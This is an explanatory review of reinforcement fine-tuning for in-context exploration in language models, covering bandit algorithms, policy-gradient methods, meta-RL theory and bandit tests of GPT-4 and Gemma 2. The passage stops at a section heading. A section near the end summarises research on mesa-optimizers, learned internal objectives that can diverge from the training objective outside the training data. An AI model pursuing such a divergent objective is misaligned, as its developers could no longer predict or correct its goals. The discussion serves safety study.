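# Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Language Models for In-Context Exploration and Self-Correction

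## Background: exploring, adapting and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, the text it can read at that moment. Developers normally freeze the weights before release, but the model's behaviour can still change during use because the context grows. When the model acts in an environment, the context comes to include a record of its actions and their results. Reinforcement fine-tuning for in-context exploration and self-correction is further training meant to make a model use that record well, so that it chooses actions that reveal missing information and corrects its wrong answers while keeping the right ones right. Models without such training have often done both badly. Researchers don't yet know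 whether the training gives a model a general way of adapting or only better habits on familiar kinds of task.

### Weights and context

Training a language model by changing its weights is slow, but the changes last. The training algorithm runs the model on many examples, works out which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes those changes, and repeats. Adapting through the context is quicker, but the model loses what it picked up when the conversation ends. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes in-context learning as solving a problem from a description and data in the prompt, without updating the model's parameters. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea from predicting to acting. During in-context exploration, the model chooses its actions based on the history in its context, without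 weight updates or a hand-written strategy.

The game of twenty questions illustrates the different roles of a model's weights and its context. One player holds a secret word, and the model can ask up to twenty yes-or-no questions to find it. A *task instance* is one particular problem with its own hidden facts, in this case a single secret word such as "lighthouse". A *turn* is one action by the model and the reply it receives, such as the question "Is it alive?" and the answer "no". An *attempt* is one complete try at the instance, from the first question to the final guess (most papers say "episode"). If the model gets a second attempt at "lighthouse" with the first still in its context, it can build on the answers it already has. Those answers don't help with a new word, but the same questioning strategy still applies. Twenty questions that each split the remaining candidates in half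 can identify one word among 2^20, a little over a million, while guessing words one by one rules out twenty at most.

Suppose every training game used the same word, "lighthouse". The model would learn to guess it immediately, which wins every time and requires no exploration. If each game uses a new word, the model can still memorize a list of likely words but not the answer itself, so training begins to reward a strategy for finding answers. Meta-reinforcement learning uses this idea by training over many task instances and rewarding the model for its whole experience of each. Self-correction poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. The first answer is in the context, and the model must decide whether to keep it, often with no outside signal that it was wrong.

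### The multi-armed bandit

Success at twenty questions depends on vocabulary and general knowledge as well as on exploring. To study exploration by itself, researchers use the multi-armed bandit. Slivkins (2019) describes the basic version in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. An algorithm chooses among K options, or arms, for T rounds. Each round it pulls one arm and receives a random reward between 0 and 1, whose average depends only on the arm and never changes. The algorithm does not know the averages, and it never sees the rewards it would have received from the other arms. The name comes from American slang for a slot machine, but Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) recount in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that Thompson first studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient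 while still learning which treatment works.

Every pull therefore earns a reward now (exploitation) and provides information about that arm (exploration). An arm that looks second-best may be worth pulling for that information alone.

The standard measure of performance is regret, the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm:

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)$$

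Here μ* is the best arm's average reward, r_t is the reward in round t, and the second term is the algorithm's expected total reward. For example, a bandit might have five arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The best arm gives 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four with probability 0.4. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used this bandit as their hard case, and Nie and colleagues reused its reward probabilities. Over 100 rounds, always pulling the best arm yields 60 on average. Pulling arms at random yields 44, a regret of 16, and always pulling one of the worse arms yields 40, a regret of 20. Each pull of a worse arm adds 0.2 to the regret, so the total is 0.2 times the expected number of such pulls.

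Theorists mostly study how regret grows with T. If it grows in proportion to T, the algorithm is still making the same mistakes at the end as at the start. The goal is slower growth, because the average loss per round then shrinks toward zero.

### Three rules for choosing an arm

The greedy rule tries each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. It ignores how many pulls each average is based on.

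UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each average and pulls the arm with the highest sum. Nie and colleagues write the bonus as $\alpha\sqrt{\ln(t)/N}$, where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the algorithm has pulled that arm, and α is a constant that sets how strongly the rule leans toward exploring. The bonus shrinks as N grows, and creeps up again, very slowly, while an arm lies idle. With α = 0.5, after ten pulls, the sums might stand like this:

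| Arm | Pulls | Average | Bonus | Average plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.04 |

Greedy chooses A because its average reward is higher, 0.60 to 0.50. UCB adds an exploration bonus to each average and chooses B, 1.04 to 0.87, because B has been pulled only twice and could still be the better arm. If B then gives a reward of 0, its average drops to 0.33 and its sum to about 0.78, so UCB returns to A after one pull. If B gives a reward of 1, UCB stays with it.

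The bonus also has a formal justification. Slivkins uses a much larger one, $\sqrt{2\ln(T)/N}$, and shows that, for a fixed number of pulls, an arm's observed average differs from its true average by more than this with probability at most 2/T^4. The observed average plus the bonus is therefore almost always at least the arm's true average. If UCB pulls arm a, then a's sum was at least as high as the best arm's sum, which was at least μ*. Since a's observed average exceeds its true average by at most one bonus, its true average plus two bonuses must be at least μ*. UCB can therefore pull an arm whose true average is Δ below the best only while Δ is at most twice that arm's bonus, which shrinks with every pull. As a result, regret grows only logarithmically with T when the gaps are fixed, and at worst roughly as √(KT log T).

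These guarantees concern long runs. For the five-armed bandit, with a gap of 0.2 and T = 100, the argument gives an upper limit of about 920 pulls of a single poor arm, although the game has only 100 rounds. People who run short experiments therefore choose a smaller bonus from experience, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues call their choice of constant a heuristic.

Thompson sampling explores through random draws instead of a bonus. For arms with rewards of 0 or 1, it starts by treating every average reward between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule after each pull. In each round it draws one plausible average reward per arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Draws for a well-tested arm stay close to its observed average, while draws for a barely tested arm vary widely and are sometimes the highest. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*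 (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions. After a thousand trials each, the estimated average reward is near 0.6 for the first action and near 0.4 for the second. The third is also estimated at about 0.4, but from only a handful of trials. A greedy rule would always pick the first. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each is the best. The ε-greedy method, which adds random choices to the greedy rule, would spread its experiments evenly and so test the second action as often as the uncertain third, even though the second is almost certainly not the best.

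### How greed fails

On the five-armed bandit, greedy can lose the best arm for good within five pulls. The best arm pays 0 on its first pull with probability 0.4. At least one of the other four pays 1 on its first pull with probability 1 − 0.6^4, or about 0.87. When both happen, the best arm's average is 0 and some other arm's average is above 0. It will stay above 0 however badly that arm does afterwards, since one success never leaves the record. Greedy always prefers an average above 0 to an average of 0, so it never pulls the best arm again. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, prove this step for any number of arms. The probability is

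0.4 × (1 − 0.6^4) ≈ 0.35.

Roughly one run in three is lost before the sixth pull, and no number of further rounds will save it.

The 35% is a lower bound, because greedy can also abandon the best arm later, after a good start and a run of bad luck. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated each rule a thousand times on this bandit. In 48% of the 100-round runs, greedy never pulled the best arm in the second half, compared with 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling. They call it a suffix failure when a rule never pulls the best arm again after some point. Pulling each arm n times at the start, instead of once, makes this failure less likely, but its probability falls no faster than in proportion to 1/√n.

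Yet greedy can score well over a short game. In the same simulations, lengthened to 200 rounds, its median reward was 0.60, on a scale where 1 means always pulling the best arm and 0 means never pulling it. Thompson sampling scored 0.59. Slightly less than half of the greedy runs had failed, so the median run was one that had not, and it had lost no reward to exploration. Because the median doesn't reveal these failures, it helps to count suffix failures as well as rewards.

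Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that near-greedy rules are often the right choice when time is short. Exploration loses some reward in every run, while greedy play loses a lot in some runs and nothing in the rest, so the better rule depends on how long the game lasts and how often greedy play gets stuck. Their rule still picks the arm with the highest score, but it scores each arm as (successes + α)/(pulls + β), which adds α imaginary successes and β imaginary pulls to the arm's record. (This α is unrelated to UCB's constant.) With α = β = 1, an arm whose first pull paid 0 scores 0.5 instead of 0. On the five-armed bandit, the poor arms' scores drift down toward 0.4, so the rule returns to the best arm at least once more. A second 0 would lower that arm's score to 0.33, and the rule might never pick it again, so this much optimism makes getting stuck less likely but doesn't prevent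 it. In their experiments, well-tuned rules of this kind matched or beat Thompson sampling. Whether a model that explores little is choosing badly therefore depends on the horizon and on how noisy the payouts are.

### Fine-tuning on examples and on rewards

All of these rules are short programs. A language model has no such program unless training has put something like one into its weights, and several training methods attempt this.

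Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given responses by raising the probability it assigns to each token of a response, given the text before it. Nie and colleagues applied this to bandits by recording UCB's choices and training a model to predict UCB's next pull from the history so far. The method needs a person or algorithm that already acts well, and it teaches only by showing what to do. Methods that compare better responses with worse ones also teach a model what to avoid, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

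Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the given response with a score. The model, which this literature calls the policy, produces a response of its own, something scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The basic form is the policy gradient. For a response a to a prompt s, it moves the weights in the direction

$$A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the response, and A, the advantage, is the reward minus a baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The baseline is an estimate of what the model would have scored anyway. Without it, a response worth 10 and a response worth 11 would both get a strong push upward, and only after a great many samples would the small difference between them show. With a baseline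 of 10.5, one goes up and the other down. Subtracting it does not bias the result on average, provided that the baseline does not depend on the response in question.

In a multi-turn task, the response is everything the model writes during the attempt. The environment's replies are part of the context, and training does not teach the model to produce them.

Generating responses is expensive, so developers like to take several steps on each batch. After the first step the model is no longer quite the one that produced the batch, and large steps on stale data can wreck it. PPO, proximal policy optimization, limits the damage. It tracks the ratio ρ between the response's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights that generated it, and maximises

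$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it and its advantage is positive. PPO raises the probability until it reaches 0.12, where the objective becomes flat. If the advantage is negative, PPO lowers the probability until it reaches 0.08. Lambert notes that the limit works in one direction only, so if the probability has moved the wrong way, the full correction still applies. In practice, PPO gets its baseline from a second network, often called the critic, which predicts future reward from every point in the text. The advantage can then differ from token to token, so a good early question need not be penalized for a bad final guess.

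*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that saves memory by dropping the critic. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. Four answers with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 3 have an average reward of 1, so their advantages are −1, −1, 0 and 2. The usual version then divides these advantages by the group's standard deviation, about 1.22 here, which gives −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63.

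The method has two consequences for tasks with many turns. First, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a clever question in a lost game becomes less likely along with the rest of that game. Second, if all the attempts in a group score the same, as when the model always fails a task or always solves it, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them about the task.

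The algorithm therefore depends on attempts that differ from one another, which gives "exploration" a second meaning in the literature. In exploration within the context, the weights are fixed, and the model pulls arm B or asks an unusual question because the reply will help it later in the same task instance. In exploration by the training process, the model produces varied outputs, and the algorithm scores them and updates the weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

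Preference training works from pairs. Its best-known form, DPO (direct preference optimization), takes two responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\Big).$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and β sets how closely the model should stay to that copy. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Pairs can be made without human judgement, for example from a quick win and a failed attempt at the same game. DPO needs no critic and, in its basic form, no fresh samples during training, which saves computation when every attempt takes many turns. However,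 the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so training can widen the gap while making both less likely. Some versions add a supervised term on the preferred response to prevent this.

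## Theory: when reward makes exploration worth learning

Reinforcement fine-tuning rewards only results, but a network can still learn a rule for exploring if exploring improves those results. Two groups showed this in 2016 with small recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. The training algorithm adjusted the weights slowly over thousands of task instances and then stopped. On a new instance, the frozen network still improved with experience, because each reward changed its hidden state, which influenced its next choice. In a language model, the context serves the same purpose as the hidden state.

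### Slow training, fast learning

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses one reinforcement learning algorithm to produce another, hence the name. At every step, the network receives the current observation, its last action, the resulting reward and a flag that marks the end of an attempt. Its hidden state carries over between attempts at the same task instance and resets when a new instance begins. Training maximizes the total reward over all attempts at an instance. Weight updates come too late to help with the current instance, so the network can adapt to it only through its hidden state. If different instances call for different actions, a network that doesn't use its history can't do well on all of them.

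They tested this on bandits whose arms pay 1 or 0, with each arm's payout probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. The table gives average total rewards. The Gittins index is a rule that scores each arm separately. It is Bayes-optimal in an endless game where later rewards count for less, meaning that no other rule earns more on average for a player who knows how the payout probabilities were drawn but not their values.

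| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With ten pulls, the greedy strategy does about as well as anything else, so RL²'s score isn't evidence that it explores. With a hundred pulls, RL² beats greedy by about four points and matches the hand-designed rules for the problem. In the largest game, it falls well behind those rules.

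Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) arrived at nearly the same method in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They trained a recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new bandits. The best versions of the network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, but not lower than the Gittins index.

A stricter test used eleven arms and five pulls. One arm gives a reward of 5, nine give 1, and the position of the best arm changes from instance to instance. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identifies the best arm. Pulling it first yields 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for a random pick among the other ten, but the player can then collect 5 four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the ten arms one by one and staying with the best once it turns up yields only 11 on average. The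 trained network pulled the informative arm once and then switched directly to the best one. Thompson sampling tried the ten arms one by one, even with the correct prior, because it only pulls arms that might be the best, and the informative arm never is.

### Why the best strategy explores

Pedro Ortega and colleagues gave a general account of such results in 2019. Write ω for the hidden facts of a task instance, p(ω) for their distribution in training, and h for the history of actions and rewards so far. Training looks for the policy π, a rule from histories to actions, with the highest average total reward over H steps:

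$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim p(\omega)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big].$$

The policy can't see ω and has only h to go on. Now group the training runs by history. Among all the runs that have reached the same h, the hidden facts follow the distribution p(ω | h), which is what Bayes' rule gives for someone who started from p(ω) and then saw h. The action that does best on average over those runs is therefore the best action given that evidence. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule, since sampling many instances does the averaging. The value V(h) of having reached a history, meaning the most that a policy can expect to earn from there on, satisfies

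$$V(h) = \max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + V(h,a,r)\ \big|\ h,a\,\big].$$

Here r is the immediate reward, and V(h,a,r) is the value of the longer history that includes it, which captures the later benefit of any information gained. A policy that satisfies this equation at every history is Bayes-optimal for the training distribution, so it explores exactly when doing so increases expected return.

A game with two arms shows the trade-off between exploring and taking a known reward. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.6. Arm B gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, with equal probability. With one pull, A is better because B's expected reward is only 0.5. With three pulls, always choosing A gives a total of 1.8. Trying B first gives 3 if B is good and 1.2 if B is bad, because the player then returns to A for the last two pulls. The average is 2.1. It falls to 1.9 if the player waits until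 the second pull to try B, and to 1.7 if the player waits until the last.

Suppose that the next pull counts only g times as much as the present one, and the pull after that g² times as much. Staying with A is then worth 0.6 + 0.6(g + g²). Trying B first is worth 0.5 + 0.8(g + g²), because a player who knows what B pays earns 0.8 per pull on average. B comes out ahead when

$$g + g^2 > 0.5, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad g > \frac{\sqrt{3}-1}{2} \approx 0.37.$$

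Below that value, the best policy never looks at B.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, all small enough that the Bayes-optimal answers are known. After training, the networks' rewards and predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones. On a bandit with payouts of 1 and 0, an optimal player needs to remember only the number of successes and failures on each arm. The researchers fitted a map from these counts to the network's hidden states, and when they fed the mapped states back into the network, it made nearly the same choices. A map from hidden states to counts also worked. The similar choices are better evidence than the match between states, because untrained networks' states often matched about as well.

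### What fails without each condition

The argument holds only if task instances differ in their hidden facts. If B always gave a reward of 1 in training, a network would learn to pull B, just as it would learn to guess a secret word that never changed. The facts must also stay fixed within an instance. If B's reward changed at random after each pull, a success would not help predict later rewards, and A would be the right choice on every pull.

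Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, varied the average number of pulls in each instance of a three-armed bandit. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of each arm. The model always pulled the arm with the highest estimate, with no bonus for exploring. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a player who knows the best arm, it reached 0.70 when an instance lasted 30 pulls on average, 0.33 with three pulls and 0.04 with one. Thompson sampling fell just as steeply, from 0.61 to 0.09 to below zero. Most of the drop therefore reflects how little any player can gain from information in a short instance.

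Observations have to carry information about what will earn reward. A player who tries B but never learns the resulting reward can do no better than return to A, for an expected total of 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7, less than the 1.8 from ignoring B. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their network's input, it performed at chance level on every bandit, even the easiest. The algorithm that adjusted the weights still received every reward, but that can't replace including the results in the network's input. A language model whose context lists its past actions without their outcomes would have the same problem.

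The result of exploring must still be in the model's context when it makes its next choice. If the outcome of the first pull has dropped out of the context by the second, the sum is 1.7 again. When Rentschler and Roberts shortened their model's context, its score on the three-armed bandit fell sharply, from 0.55 with 64 tokens to −0.05 with 32. In a small grid world, where the model had to find a path to a goal and avoid holes, each attempt took many more tokens, and the score fell from 0.67 with 1,024 tokens to 0.12 with 256.

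Finally, the reward has to account for how the model later uses the information. The discount factor g does this in the two-arm game, and LaMer, a method for training language models over several attempts at a task, applies a similar discount between attempts. Single-attempt training amounts to setting this factor to zero, so a first attempt that fails but reveals the answer is scored only as a failure. It still rewards exploration within an attempt, because a reward for winning at twenty questions also reinforces the early questions that led to the win.

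This last condition was less strict in practice than the theory suggests. When Rentschler and Roberts set the discount between attempts to zero, their grid-world score fell from 0.67 to 0.41, as expected, but performance hardly changed in the bandit, where every pull is an attempt. They attribute this to a "pseudo-Thompson Sampling effect". With little evidence in the context, the model's value estimates vary with accidental details of the text, so its choices look random at first and settle as results come in, similar to what Thompson sampling does by design. The two-arm game would be a harder test for such a model, because A is better by a clear 0.1 on the first pull, and a model that estimated values accurately but ignored future reward would never try B.

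Their training data also helped because it came from uniformly random actions, so it included every arm's results no matter what the model would have chosen. Reinforcement fine-tuning usually learns only from the model's own responses, which may never include B.

### Between the optimum and a trained model

All of this describes the best policy for a distribution. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two conditions for training to reach that policy: a sufficiently expressive model and an optimization procedure that finds the global optimum. Gradient training doesn't guarantee the second. For example, RL² fell short of the Gittins rule with 50 arms, but the same network matched it when Duan and colleagues used supervised learning to train it on games played by the rule. The network could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found it. Wang and colleagues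 saw large differences between runs in a task where the network must learn from one trial which of two unfamiliar pictures brings a reward. With the best settings and the better of two designs, 43% of runs reached top performance.

The two-arm game suggests one reason. If a network that mostly pulls A tries B first and then returns to A regardless of the result, its average reward is 1.7, compared with 1.8 for always pulling A, so training makes trying B rarer. Let u be the probability that the network stays with B after B gives a reward of 1. Trying B first then has an average reward of 1.7 + 0.4u, which exceeds 1.8 only when u is above a quarter. Gathering information and acting on it are separate behaviors, and neither increases reward without the other. Training does reinforce staying with a good B, but only in runs where the network tried B first, and those runs become rarer as training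 continues to favor A.

A pretrained language model may well start past that point, since it can already use results in its context to some degree. Fine-tuning would then mainly have to make it try B more often, which would strengthen an ability rather than create one. The 2016 networks are a poor guide here because all their adaptive behaviour came from training on the task distribution. Rentschler and Roberts started from a pretrained model, but their comparisons vary structure, memory and horizon, so they don't show how much the pretraining contributed. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, observe that large models increasingly show behaviours that once required special training, but they think it is still hard to say how far this is genuine meta-learning.

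The exploration strategy a network learns also depends on its capacity. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on two-armed bandits with a cap on the number of bits needed to store their weights. Under the tightest caps, the networks made noisy comparisons of average rewards. Under looser caps, their choices came to resemble Thompson sampling, and under the loosest they also showed a slight preference for uncertain arms, as UCB does. The best strategy for a low-capacity network thus differs in kind from the Bayes-optimal one, rather than only being noisier.

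The argument also doesn't cover behavior outside the training distribution. With three pulls, trying B first is worthwhile only if B is good in more than a third of instances. A network trained where B was good half the time will still try B first where B is good one time in ten, and will average 1.38 instead of the 1.8 it would get by never trying B. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes this as a general trait of Bayes-optimal agents, which act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known.

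Wang and colleagues trained networks on two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities always add up to 1, so that every pull is informative about both arms. These networks did better on such bandits than networks trained on independent arms, but worse when the arms were independent. However, training on payout probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 worked about as well for the harder pair of 0.4 and 0.6 as training on that pair directly, while training on the hard pair transferred poorly to the others. A network can therefore score well on familiar tasks whether it has learned a general rule or a narrow one, and only tests on unfamiliar tasks can distinguish the two.

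### Learned optimization

AI safety researchers had another reason to care whether training produces learning algorithms. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Developers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which may match it on the training data and differ elsewhere. For example, an agent might learn to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and the difference shows only when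 it meets a blue door.

They expect varied task instances to favour mesa-optimizers, and sketch why in a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, one for each time a search halves the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of search of its own costs f(x), and the rest goes into tuning behaviour for N different instances. Each instance then gets

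$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a network that can do 10 bits of search uses 500 of them. With ten instances, direct tuning gives each one 100 bits, while the network that searches gives each one 60. With a thousand instances, direct tuning gives each one 1 bit, and the network that searches gives each one 10.5. Hubinger and colleagues also say that such networks are easier to build when they can store and recall information. Learned exploration also requires variety and memory, among other conditions, and Hubinger and colleagues judged that the work of Duan and Wang had come closer than any other existing research to producing mesa-optimizers.

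A 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, discussed an interview with Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind and a co-author of Wang's paper. Botvinick had said that his group did not set out to build a system that learns to learn. They had trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks, and a second learning algorithm had appeared in it. He thought this happens whenever a system has memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and its tasks resemble one another. The post called it "a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization" and expressed alarm at how easily it seemed to arise.

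Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory". When an agent can't see everything relevant to its task, the best policy has to depend on what it has observed so far, and in a bandit that means exploring first and exploiting afterwards. Shah accepted calling the result a learning algorithm and agreed that the learning takes place in the network's activations, but objected to treating it as surprising, since anyone who had worked out the optimal policy would have predicted it. Another commenter asked why, in that case, experienced machine learning researchers had been surprised.

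Shah's point follows from the two-arm game, where the best three-pull policy has to respond to the reward from B. A network that plays this way need not be a mesa-optimizer, because the rule "try B, keep it if it gives a reward, otherwise return to A" earns the full 2.1 without searching through any plans. Another commenter on the post similarly objected that simply repeating whatever had recently been rewarded could explain the behaviour. Someone answered that the networks track the statistics a Bayesian would need, and Mikulik and colleagues published evidence for this later that year. But tracking those statistics isn't search either. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, and many different structures could achieve a high score on bandits.

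## Tests of models without exploration training

A pretrained language model may have learned something about exploration from its training text, which describes bandit algorithms and a great deal of trial and error. Several groups have measured how much of this appears in models' choices by having existing models play games and changing only the prompt. As far as outsiders can tell, these models were not fine-tuned for the games, though the developers of the commercial ones don't publish their full training details.

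### GPT-4 and the five-armed bandit

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the founding test in 2024 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They used the five-armed bandit from the background section, where one arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. In each round the model read a description of the game and the history so far, then named an arm. Small changes of wording can alter what a model does, so they built the prompt from five either-or choices, which gives 2^5 = 32 designs:

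- The arms are buttons to press, or advertisements to show to users.
- The wording is neutral, or it hints at balancing exploration and exploitation.
- The history is a raw list of rounds, or a summary with each arm's number of pulls and average reward.
- The model names one arm, or gives a probability for each arm and lets a program draw one.
- The model answers at once, or reasons in writing first.

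The basic prompt presents the arms as buttons, uses neutral wording, includes the raw history, and requires a single arm as the answer, without reasoning. GPT-4 was slow and expensive at the time, so it was tested on only ten representative setups, with ten runs of 100 rounds each.

Ten runs are too few to compare rewards. Suppose that a model finds the best arm in half of its runs, for a total reward of about 60, and misses it in the other half, for about 40. Including the randomness of the rewards themselves, the total for one run has a standard deviation of about 11, and the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 3.5. In the researchers' simulations, UCB's median reward was only 3 points above greedy's. They therefore looked for behaviour that would greatly reduce the reward in a longer game. One such behaviour was a suffix failure, in which a run never pulls the best arm in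 its second half. The opposite fault is to keep pulling all the arms about equally often without settling on one. They measured this by multiplying the least-used arm's share of pulls by five, the number of arms, so that 1 means perfectly even play.

| Player, 100 rounds | Median reward (0 to 1) | Suffix failures | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 |
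| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summary | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with reasoning | 0.35 | 50% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB, even though it abandoned the best arm in half of its runs. Neither a summary nor written reasoning helped by itself. Asking for probabilities removed the suffix failures, but GPT-4 then kept spreading its pulls over all five arms and earned much less than UCB or Thompson sampling over 200 rounds.

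Only one setup, which combined the hint, the summary and a reminder at the end of each prompt to reason first, avoided both faults. In a longer test of 40 runs of 200 rounds, it had suffix failures in 3% of runs, against 12% for the same prompt with a raw history. The researchers concluded that the outside summary was essential, but those percentages amount to one run and five runs, a difference that could be chance. The evidence that the basic prompt fails is stronger. When the researchers extended its test to 500 rounds, more than 60% of the 20 runs had suffix failures, and GPT-4's reward fell well behind UCB's.

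The summary matters because it gives the model the same figures that UCB uses. A five-armed bandit always has such a summary. In a task with many different situations, however, the model may see each one only once or twice, so averaging the results for each situation barely shortens the record. Someone would have to design a better summary, which is much of the problem the model was supposed to solve.

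GPT-4 did much better on an easier bandit with four arms and a gap of 0.5. Most setups avoided suffix failures there while playing almost greedily, which works well when a few pulls are enough to reveal the best arm. On the harder bandit, its play was neither fully greedy nor random, and the researchers couldn't identify what was wrong with it. They showed GPT-3.5 histories of 30 rounds and recorded its next choice, but the results depended heavily on how the histories were generated. UCB picked the least-pulled arm in 46% of histories made of random pulls and in 9% of histories it had generated. Some setups that failed over whole games made single choices well within the range of the good algorithms.

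### Working out the right arm and choosing another

A model can fail to explore because it doesn't work out which arm is worth trying, or because it does but chooses another. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguished between these causes in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model played 64 bandits of 50 rounds. With ten arms, the smallest model tried four on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. They tried hardly any new arms after the tenth round. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only about a quarter of the arms. With 20 arms, even the largest models left more than half untried.

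Leaving arms untried isn't always a mistake in so short a game. In the paper's main comparison, the true averages lay between 0 and 1, and each payout had a standard deviation of 1. Pulling every arm five times would use all 50 rounds of the ten-arm game and still leave a typical error of 0.45 in each estimated average, more than most differences between arms. With 20 arms, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB, which spends its first 20 rounds trying each arm once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game. The result also fits Zhou and colleagues' argument that near-greedy play suits short, noisy games. With ten arms, though, the models' regret stayed well above UCB's.

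The smallest model had a cruder fault, copying the most frequent action in its context. The researchers took a short random history, repeated its last action up to 100 times and recorded which arm the model chose next. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, although another arm in its context had given a higher reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose the best arm in its context. The researchers suspect that the copying comes from pretraining on text, where a word that has been repeated many times is likely to appear again.

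They then told the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB rule, compute each arm's UCB value and act on the result. Its calculation ranked the right arm first in 87% of cases. Even when the calculation was correct, the model chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the arms it had already tried. (This greedy share is 64% in the paper's introduction, but 58% in the results and the chart behind them.) UCB always ranks an untried arm above the others, so by the researchers' definitions the two choices can differ only while some arm is still untried. The model therefore failed to take a new arm when its own calculation called for one. When the researchers made it try every arm once at the start, its regret came close to UCB's. Reinforcement fine-tuning later reduced some of these faults in the smaller models.

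### Reading results and proposing options

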